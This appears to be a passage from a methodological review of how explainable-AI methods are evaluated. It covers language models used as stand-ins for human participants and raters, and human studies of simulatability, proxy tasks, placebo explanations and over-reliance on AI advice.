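The score could have succeeded because the simulated listener had a narrow view. A listener who could see the treasure would need no message, so the score has to be computed with a listener who lacks some information. But Zhou and colleagues did not test a listener with a wider view or the complete map, so the study cannot show how much the narrow view improved the ranking.

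In one alternative score, the language model chose each move directly from the message and what was visible nearby, without making a plan. Once the researchers accounted for the full score, this alternative and the length of the message each added almost nothing to the prediction of people's ratings. Removing replanning or success from the full score made its predictions much worse, while removing path length had a smaller effect. These results suggest that a narrow view was not enough by itself, and that it was important to model how hard it is to turn a message into a workable plan.

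The comparison is biased towards the full score, however. The researchers chose the messages using that score, which guaranteed large differences on it but not on the alternatives. They also tested the scores only against ratings from people who could see the whole map. A fairer test would choose messages at random, vary how much the simulated listener can see, and check which version best predicts the paths of people who have only the narrow view.

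SimEvals provide some evidence that a detailed model of the reader is not always necessary. The agents receive the same information as the participants but don't model their confusion or fatigue, and SimEvals still identified the explanations that helped people most. Modeling human limits may matter more when explanations contain similar amounts of information but differ in how easy they are to use.

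Even then, the simulated limits have to match those of real people. Zhou and colleagues found 15 messages that people rated highly but that often failed with the simulated listener. These averaged 35 words, and 60% counted out steps, which is risky for the simulated listener because one wrong step can spoil the rest of its route. Another 19 messages worked well for the simulated listener but got lower ratings from people. These averaged 17 words and usually just pointed to a landmark.

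## Language models in place of study participants

Researchers must train a SimEvals agent on examples with known answers, sometimes hundreds of them, before it can do a participant's task. With a large language model, they can skip this step and put the instructions, the case and the explanation in a prompt, ask the model to act as a participant, and record its answer.

Language models have also learned from human writing, including what diabetes is and how people tend to answer questionnaires. This could make them more realistic than trained agents, since people bring background knowledge to a study too. Language models read the instructions, so a model might have misread the SHAP scores as many people did in the pilot of the furniture task.

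The same knowledge can also make a language model unlike the participants. It may do the task well without any explanation, or it may have learned the published results of the study it is supposed to repeat. A trained agent can extract more information from an explanation than people would and still be useful, because researchers use it to find out how much information the explanation contains. But they use a language model to predict how people would respond, so its results are useful only if it responds enough like them.

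### Using an explanation and rating it

A language model can stand in for a participant in two ways. It can do the participant's task, such as predicting the base model's output, and researchers can mark its answers right or wrong. Or it can rate the explanation, for example for helpfulness, which gives only an opinion. (Language models can also audit a base model in their own right, but then they aren't standing in for anyone.)

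Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tried both by repeating a study by Celar and Byrne. The original participants saw an app's predictions about either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. They rated the helpfulness of 16 causal or counterfactual explanations. They then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations and said how confident they were.

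Seven language models answered the same questions. People can use what they learn from the first 16 cases on the next 16, but a language model that receives each question separately has no memory of the earlier ones. The researchers therefore ran the study in two ways. In one, the language model kept the whole conversation. In the other, it started afresh each time, and the prompt for a new case included the first 16 as worked examples.

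Bombassei De Bona and colleagues report that language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but that agreement varied between models and depended on memory and on randomness in the answers. They distinguish between reaching the same conclusion as people, such as that one kind of explanation is more helpful, and giving the same ratings. A researcher who only wants to choose the better explanation needs the models to match people's conclusions, not their ratings.

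### Five human studies and 14 language models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested this kind of agreement more widely by giving adapted versions of five human studies to 14 language models that accept images as well as text. For four of the studies, they ranked the explanations by each model's average result and calculated the rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The table gives the averages over the 14 models.

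| Area | What the language model did | Human ranking, best first | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Studied explained examples, then classified new cases | Counterfactual, causal, no explanation | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predicted people's incomes, with or without AI advice | Advice with similar examples, no advice, advice with feature weights | 0.67 |
| Engagement | Rated how likely it was to see a recommended film | Six conditions, two of them tied | 0.76 |
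| Model improvement | Changed training data to make a model more accurate | Hybrid, data-centric and model-centric dashboards | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Rated its willingness to carry out a plan for getting a loan | None: the score is the correlation between low cost and willingness | 0.51 |

The highest average comes from an area where the language models only gave ratings. The recourse results are also based on ratings, but they measure whether the language models preferred cheaper plans, not whether they agreed with a human ranking. Kenny and colleagues wrote 200 new plans for this test because they could not get the original materials. People in the original study had only moderately preferred cheaper plans, so a higher correlation isn't necessarily closer to human behaviour. For example, if the human correlation were 0.50, language models that scored 0.76 and 0.24 would be equally far from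 it.

Teaching, reliance and model improvement are better tests because the researchers could score performance. In the original teaching study, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels. Their accuracy was 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. Language models probably know the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about five unnamed features.

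In every condition, the language models saw five examples with the right answers. The causal condition also named one feature that contributed to each answer. The counterfactual condition added an altered version of each example with the opposite answer, which doubled the number of labelled examples. Almost any learner would benefit from the extra examples, so a language model could reproduce the human ranking without responding to explanations as people do.

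### Improving a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), the human study behind the model-improvement test, measured whether explanations helped people repair a model, which is close to real debugging. The participants were 70 healthcare professionals, including nurses, paramedics and trainees. They were given a model that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women, which had problems such as outliers and far too many zeros.

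Participants had 15 minutes to make the model more accurate by changing its training data. They could remove a feature, exclude patients with values outside a chosen range, or let the program correct problems it had detected. The program retrained the model after each change and showed the new accuracy, and participants kept the most accurate version they had found.

Each participant used one of three dashboards. The data-centric dashboard described the training data and its likely faults. The model-centric dashboard showed each feature's SHAP importance and the main rules that approximated the model's decisions. The hybrid dashboard showed everything from the other two.

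People with the hybrid dashboard produced significantly more accurate models than people with the data-centric one (p = 0.004) or the model-centric one (p = 0.001), though they also reported a heavier workload. The other two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102). In the hybrid group, 88.8% of people improved on the starting accuracy. According to the paper, 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group did so, but these percentages fit the reported group sizes of 25 and 27 only if they are reversed, so either the percentages or the group sizes may have been swapped. Every group had explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether any dashboard was better than none.

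In the version for language models, each model had five attempts to choose the features and the permitted ranges, and could not use automatic corrections. It saw the results of its earlier attempts, and its score was the best accuracy it reached. The researchers repeated this 100 times per dashboard for all but one model.

Six of the 14 language models reproduced the human ranking, and another six scored 0.50, which means they swapped two neighbouring dashboards. The two Claude models from 2026, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, scored −0.50. With three conditions, this score is possible only if the condition that ranked first in the human study ranks below the one that ranked last. Both Claude models therefore did better with the model-centric dashboard than with the hybrid one, the reverse of the clearest difference in the human study. However, both had exactly reproduced the human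 rankings for teaching and reliance.

This failure is also uncertain, because the intervals for both Claude models ran from −1.00 to about 0.50. The measure of success was coarse, because Kenny and colleagues calculated accuracy on 116 patients and each patient changed it by 0.86 percentage points. Of the 420 fourth attempts they examined, only 40 set a new best accuracy, 19 of them by exactly one patient.

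### When a ranking survives

A language model can be much more accurate than people and still rank explanations in the same order. Suppose that people do better with explanation A than with explanation B. Let H be the human average for an explanation, M the language model's average, and e the language model's error, so that M = H + e. Subtracting B from A gives

M(A) − M(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

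The first bracket is the human gap, which is positive. The left side is certain to be positive too if

|e(A) − e(B)| < H(A) − H(B)

The language model preserves the ranking of two explanations if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between their human results. The errors can be large as long as they are similar. The table applies this condition to the human results for counterfactual and causal explanations in the teaching study, with invented errors for the language model.

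| | Counterfactual | Causal | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.6% | 61.4% | |
| Language model, errors of +19 and +20 points | 82.6% | 81.4% | Preserved |
| Language model, errors of +19 and +22 points | 82.6% | 83.4% | Reversed |

The human gap is 2.2 points. The errors differ by 1 point in the second row, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and by 3 points in the third, which reverses it. A difference larger than the gap does not change the ranking if it favours the better explanation. For example, errors of +22 and +19 points would preserve the ranking but widen the gap to 5.2 points.

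Results from language models may agree with results from people in direction but not in size. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models predict another model's answers, but that the measured benefit depended on who was predicting.

The condition also explains why a task can be too easy for a language model. If the model answered every question correctly with both explanations, its errors would be +36.4 and +38.6 points. They would differ by exactly the human gap, and the two explanations would tie. This nearly happened in a second reliance task, where the language models had to infer people's professions from short biographies. They were so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference. Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix, so the average of 0.67 for reliance covers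 only the income task.

Researchers can't check the condition directly without the human results that the language model is supposed to replace. But they may be able to guess whether the human gap is large, and language models appear more reliable when it is. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, more language models reproduced the human order when the relative gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.54. Smaller gaps take larger human studies to detect, so language models seem least reliable where they would save the most money.

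### How much the correlations show

Three conditions can be ranked in six orders. One order has a correlation of 1 with the human ranking, two have 0.50, two have −0.50 and one has −1. A language model that ranked the explanations at random would get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time, so one model's perfect score on one study is weak evidence.

The results for all the language models together are more convincing. In the three studies with three conditions, 39 of the 42 correlations were positive and 18 were perfect, while random orders would give about 21 and 7. But these correlations are not independent. The models received nearly the same prompts and probably learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to make similar errors, and the correlations involve only three human rankings.

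A crude rule that more information is always better could also do fairly well on those three rankings. It would predict the whole teaching order and the hybrid dashboard's first place. It fails on the reliance task, where it would put no advice last and score 0.50, because people averaged lower with advice and feature weights than with no advice. Nine of the 14 language models also scored 0.50 on that task, although one other order gives the same score. Only four matched the human ranking exactly. The reliance task is also a poor test of explanations by themselves, because the control condition left out both the AI's prediction and the explanation.

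The published intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the human ranking as exact. Kenny and colleagues calculated them by resampling the language models' answers but not the human results. GPT-5's interval for teaching runs from 1.00 to 1.00, although the human averages in that study were only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart. If a repeat of the human study produced a different order, GPT-5's correlation would fall even if its answers stayed the same. A language model that swapped the data-centric and model-centric dashboards in its ranking would score only 0.50, even though the human study found no significant difference between them.

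Collecting more answers from a language model doesn't solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues suggest about 100 as a starting point, because samples of that size agreed with the same model's full results on 93.4% of comparisons. That agreement shows that a model's ranking is fairly stable, but not that it matches people's. A hundred answers from one model also aren't equivalent to a hundred participants, because people differ in expertise and attention, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated sampling may not reproduce those differences.

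It is also unclear which language model to use. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall average, 0.88, but some of its lead may be luck, since it was the best of 14 models. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for people. The newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, and Claude 4.8 Opus averaged 0.61, slightly below the much older GPT-4o mini at 0.63. Kenny and colleagues recommend comparing different families of models and using the results to choose which explanations to test on people.

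### Language models as raters

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to rate explanations. They told GPT-5.4 to answer as a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and gave it explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step). The model had no task to do, so the scores can't show whether an explanation would have improved its performance.

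To validate GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main comparison paired the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings of four explanations on eight qualities. The correlation across these 32 pairs was 0.69.

This correlation reflects differences between the qualities being rated as well as differences between explanations. In the full set of ratings, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also tend to rate clarity higher than actionability, the 32 pairs could correlate positively even if people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which explanation was clearest and which was most actionable.

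Someone choosing an explanation needs GPT-5.4's ratings to agree with people's on each quality, and this agreement varied widely. The correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and for transparency, but −0.89 for actionability, the quality most closely related to making a decision. Each figure comes from only four explanations, so none is reliable. GPT-5.4 gave lower ratings when it answered as an end user than as a developer, but the human comparison averaged over the four roles, so it can't confirm that real end users and developers differ in this way.

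A more basic problem with the faithfulness ratings is that GPT-5.4 couldn't run the base model to check whether an explanation was accurate. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a score similar to deletion. They agreed much better with measures of whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. Since the prompts named the method, GPT-5.4 may have been rating SHAP's reputation as much as the explanation itself.

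Some researchers use language models to simulate the user as well as the rater. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025), Kalo, Guha and colleagues had language models play roles such as a curious citizen or a data sceptic and question a chatbot about how a system had reached its result. Another language model then rated the conversations for qualities such as clarity and correctness. The researchers did not compare these ratings with people's, and they caution that the roles may not represent real human behaviour.

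Ratings can also depend on which language model gives them. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated 9,988 of their prompts with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Claude's ratings of simplicity correlated at 0.80 with GPT-5.4's but had almost no correlation with Mistral's. Claude's and Mistral's ratings of how understandable the explanations were overall also barely agreed.

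## Predicting the model, making the decision and rating the explanation

Researchers who compare a language model's ratings with people's treat the human ratings as the standard, but a human study can also ask for predictions or decisions. Suppose participants see a loan application and an explanation of why a model recommends rejecting it. A researcher can ask them to predict what the model would recommend for another application, to decide whether they would lend the money themselves, or to rate how helpful the explanation was. In experiments that collected more than one kind of answer, the explanation people liked best was often not the one that helped them most.

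### Simulation tests and leakage

Forward simulation asks people to predict the base model's output for a given input. Counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, asks them to find a change to the input that would alter the output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead showed people an input with the model's output and asked them to predict the output for an altered version of the input, which made it easier to collect many answers.

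An explanation can make these tests too easy by revealing the model's output, as LIME's predicted probability often does. This is called leakage. For example, people shown only the note "the model refused this applicant" would score perfectly in forward simulation without learning how the model works.

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal prevented leakage by removing the explanations before people predicted the model's output, as Colin and colleagues later did. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, people saw an explanation for the original input and answered a question about the altered one.

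They also kept people from scoring well with two strategies that don't need an explanation. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who ignores it and gives the true answer will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions from the model, which reduces the score for this strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the model's output, so always predicting "no change" would also score 50%.

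### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether people had high incomes.

The forward test had four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, then predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of its predictions for the original inputs.

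Each student was tested with one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with a different kind and the other dataset. The five kinds were LIME, Anchors, a prototype method, a decision-boundary method and a composite of the other four. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a set that the classifier had learned to use for comparison. The decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. Each answer appears in it twice, once under its dataset and once under its type of test.

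| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's on census records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Among 20 comparisons, about one would reach p < 0.05 by chance even if no explanation helped. The 95% intervals extended roughly 8 to 13 points on either side, so the study could easily have missed useful gains. Chen and colleagues compared the census result with their trained agents, but that result combines both types of test, so it isn't evidence about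 forward simulation alone.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But no group did both rounds without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from studying the same examples twice.

One of their film reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two later words. The rule doesn't apply to reviews without "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict that the output would become negative. To do that, they needed to know which words were necessary for the positive prediction.

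The students also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite had the highest ratings on both datasets, although neither clearly helped with film reviews. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for census records. Both ranges include zero, and they rule out a large difference in accuracy between explanations rated one point apart.

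### Changing the model's mind

People may learn something useful about a model without being able to predict its output. For example, they might know that a certain word makes the model more likely to label a review fake, but not how the model weighs that word against all the others. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore asked people to edit inputs as well as predict outputs.

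Their base models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the two models were right 88% and 90% of the time. The 173 online participants first guessed a model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, which they could see change as they typed. They had to preserve the review's account of the stay, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff.

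Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. Explanations appeared only in practice, after the person had guessed the model's output. A test review followed every two practice reviews to make the lessons easier to remember.

The table gives the results for the more complex of the two models, a neural network called BERT. The last two kinds of explanation came from a simpler model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. This simpler model gives each word a fixed weight. One group saw these weights as highlights in the review. Another also saw lists of the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

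| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Predictions reversed in practice | Predictions reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the simpler model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's predictions. But in the test, people who had seen the word lists reversed 31.6% of the model's predictions, significantly more than the 12.4% reversed by people who had seen no explanation. The lists would have seemed useless if the study had measured only forward simulation.

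The results for Integrated Gradients show why the explanations had to be removed before the test. Its highlights significantly helped people reverse the model's predictions, but almost all of the advantage disappeared once the highlights were gone. People had probably used them to choose which words to edit without learning much that applied to other reviews.

The word lists may have worked partly because they describe the whole model, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients explain one prediction at a time. About a fifth of people's insertions and deletions in the test involved words from the lists. Someone could succeed by memorising a few of these words, with little understanding of how the model combines them. That would still be enough for an auditor who wants to know how easily a dishonest hotel could evade the model.

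The evidence for the simpler base model is weaker. Arora and colleagues report that its word weights significantly helped people in the test to lower the model's confidence, but the 95% interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero.

### The same explanations on two tasks

In decision support, people don't usually need to predict the model's advice, because they can see it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an experiment on prediction would still identify which explanation is better for making decisions.

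Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a question about whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time helped them. For half of the plates, its explanation was four photographs of plates it classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers call the photographs inductive, because people have to work out a pattern from examples, and the lists deductive, because people apply general facts about ingredients to the plate.

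In the proxy task, 183 online workers predicted what the AI would decide. They also saw the true fat content, because the aim was to test their understanding of the AI and not their knowledge of nutrition. In the real task, 102 online workers answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

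| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: examples | Real task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the AI with examples when they had to predict what it would do, but the AI with ingredient lists when they had to make decisions. Yet when the AI was wrong in the decision task, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). A designer who chose the explanation these users preferred for decisions would therefore have made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

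Examples may make some mistakes easier to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros and chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce. A person who saw four photographs of fries could notice the mismatch without knowing how much fat either dish contains.

However, the reversal was only in people's ratings, not their accuracy. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. In the real task, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two either, because people did slightly better with ingredients when the AI was right (81%, compared with 78% for examples). The proxy task therefore missed the advantage that examples had when the AI was wrong, but its accuracy scores did not favour ingredients. That advantage is also based on few cases, since each person would have seen only about three wrong recommendations with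 each kind of explanation.

The proxy task also lacked a control that Hase and Bansal used, a balance between questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. Because participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, they could have scored about 75% by always giving the true answer. They scored 64%, so the explanations seem to have led some of them away from a better strategy. Balancing the questions might have separated the two explanations more clearly.

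In the real task, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had only recommendations and 46% for those without an AI. But the people with explanations could have scored about 75% by copying every recommendation. The AI was also simulated, so the researchers could make its mistakes visible in the explanations. This limits what the study can show about existing methods, because a real model might give wrong advice with an explanation that looks reasonable.

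### Effort and attention

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. In the proxy task, people had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer. They found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding than the examples, which may be why they preferred the examples. In the real task, people could answer without reading the explanation closely. They may have glanced at a list of ingredients, taken it as a sign that the AI was competent, and accepted its recommendation.

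A smaller study unexpectedly gave this account some support. Eleven people did the real task in person while thinking aloud, yet eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more carefully. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common way to study how they use explanations, can also change how they use them.

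But the study did not measure attention, and other differences could explain the result. The 11 participants were mostly graduate students, while the earlier ones were online workers. If people were equally likely to prefer either explanation, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about 23% of the time. The 11 participants also differed from the online workers in that many said examples made errors easier to find, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples.

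A direct test would keep the decision the same and vary only how much attention people must give the explanation. For example, researchers could ask half of the participants to summarise each explanation before deciding. If the attention account is right, this group would prefer the examples and the other group would prefer the ingredient lists.

### Explanations without content

People may also give good ratings to an explanation that tells them nothing. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with placebo explanations in a chess lesson. Online workers practised on puzzles, and the program recommended the best move when they made a mistake. One group received no explanations. Another received placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew from the recommendation. A third received useful explanations, such as "This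 forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

The score for each puzzle was

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so a person who found the two correct moves in 30 seconds scored about 0.13. The average test score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with none. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant (p = 0.024), but the difference between useful explanations and none was not. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought it had explained its moves.

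A survey would therefore have missed the one clear difference in test performance. The performance results are weaker than they look, though. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Some of these people may not have been trying, but others may have been struggling because their explanations hadn't taught them enough. During practice, people with placebos also scored significantly higher than people with no explanations, although the placebos contained no information about chess. Something else about the program may have affected the scores, such as blurring the board whenever an explanation appeared.

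People without explanations were about as satisfied as people who received them, perhaps because nothing interrupted their games. The researchers had expected any coherent explanation to increase satisfaction.

### Feeling able to predict

Ratings might correspond better to performance if researchers asked about the ability they were measuring. Trust and satisfaction are only loosely related to whether someone can predict a model. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire on predictability, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

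They gave it to 200 people who had studied 20 decisions by a simple sentiment classifier and had then predicted its decisions on new sentences. The classifier added up fixed scores for the words in a sentence. Some people saw the importance of each word as a heat map, others as a bar chart, and others saw only the decisions. For two further groups without explanations, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

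People felt that the classifier was more predictable with heat maps than with bar charts, although both displayed the same numbers. The format had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted the classifier's output. Noise made their predictions less accurate, but they did not report that the classifier was less predictable.

Across all participants, the correlation between felt predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. But a statistical model that included trust, time spent and other factors found that people who felt better able to predict the classifier were moderately more accurate, and that people who trusted it more were less accurate. Schuff and colleagues point out that the link between felt predictability and accuracy differs from Hase and Bansal's earlier finding that ratings did not predict accuracy. A more specific question may therefore give a more useful rating.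 Even so, a developer who compared only the questionnaire scores would have chosen heat maps for an advantage that did not appear in people's predictions, and would have missed the harm done by the noise.

### When prediction is the real task

Predicting the model is only a proxy task for a doctor who uses its advice to make a diagnosis, but it can be the real task for someone who supervises a self-driving car. If the car might not brake for a cyclist, the supervisor has to predict this early enough to take over. A forward simulation test would then measure the ability that the explanation is supposed to improve, as long as it included situations where people could not already predict what the car would do. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a car that takes the same detour around roadworks every day and no longer needs to explain it to its user.

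An agent is a program that learns to act by maximising a reward, which can lead it to pursue a goal its engineers did not intend. To debug it, they may need to identify that goal as well as predict its next action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, another to survive, and the last to lose a life as quickly as possible.

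For each question, participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of an agent's behaviour, then chose the agent's goal from the four options. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Ease | Understanding |
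|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The video was best on every measure, so someone who chose by ratings would have picked the best explanation. The ratings of the other explanations were misleading. People rated the statement of the next action almost as highly as the video for understanding, but did little better than chance with it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on this statement, they were right only 21% of the time. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

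Even that accuracy came mostly from one clue. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. With the forecast, they identified this goal 50.5% of the time, but they were close to chance on the other three. An engineer could use the same clue, but it would not help distinguish two goals that both have positive rewards. The study also had no group that saw the game without an explanation, so it compares each method only with guessing.

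People who use a language model may also want to predict its behavior, for example to know whether they can rely on it for a question similar to one it answered correctly. The model's written rationales for its answers may help them do this, even if the rationales are not faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, tested this using counterfactual simulation.

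The study's 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a variation. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

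Explanations helped people only slightly, adding about 15 correct answers out of 700. They raised people's accuracy by 1 to 6 points for five of the seven ways of varying the questions, made no difference for one, and lowered it by 2 points for the other. The abstract therefore overstates the result for people when it reports that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. Language models doing the same task gained far more on average, about 15 points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people answered, a language model gave the same prediction as the human participant only about 60% of the time.

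The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. Participants had more trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. Some also changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes work by Limpijankit and colleagues in which the benefit also depended on the task. Explanations of longer generated answers helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

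## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

A person who gets advice from a model sees its prediction and has to judge whether it is right. In a yes-or-no decision, an explanation can raise accuracy only by changing which advice the person follows. Experiments therefore need to measure separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes people follow more of both may leave their average accuracy unchanged.

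### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a model advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. The table shows what people do with the advice, first without an explanation and then with one.

| | No explanation: followed | No explanation: overridden | Explanation: followed | Explanation: overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80) | 72 | 8 | 76 | 4 |
| Advice wrong (20) | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

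Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means overriding right advice. The explanation reduces under-reliance from 8 cases to 4 but increases over-reliance from 12 to 16. People answer 80 questions correctly both without the explanation (72 + 8) and with it (76 + 4), so a study that reported only average accuracy would find no effect.

Average accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. In this example, the explanation raises the share of right advice that people follow from 90% to 95%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 60% to 80%. If researchers chose questions so that half of the advice was wrong, the explanation would lower accuracy from 65% to 57.5%. If only a tenth of the advice was wrong, it would raise accuracy from 85% to 87.5%.

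Complementary performance means that the person and the model do better together than either does alone. For yes-or-no questions, the comparison with the model comes down to what people override:

team accuracy − model accuracy = (wrong advice overridden − right advice overridden) / number of cases

In both halves of the table the two counts are equal, so the team is exactly as accurate as the model. If these people would score 70% without advice, the advice has raised their accuracy by 10 points, but the combination still isn't complementary.

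People usually need information that the model lacks or has used badly if they are to beat it. Guo, Wu and colleagues looked for such information in the study of genuine and fake videos by comparing how much each visible feature would add to people's judgments and to the model's predictions. A flickering face would have added more to people's judgments than to the model's predictions, so people had not made full use of it. Whether the person shown had dark skin would have added more to the model's predictions, which suggests that people had made more use of this feature than the model had.

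*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled many experiments of this kind. According to Guo, Wu and colleagues, it found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman add that about half of the studies provided explanations, and that these did not significantly improve decisions. The first result can occur even when the advice helps people. In the example above, a team that scored 78% would be 8 points better than people alone but still worse than the model alone. An average over many tasks also doesn't show whether an explanation would help the staff of a particular hospital or bank.

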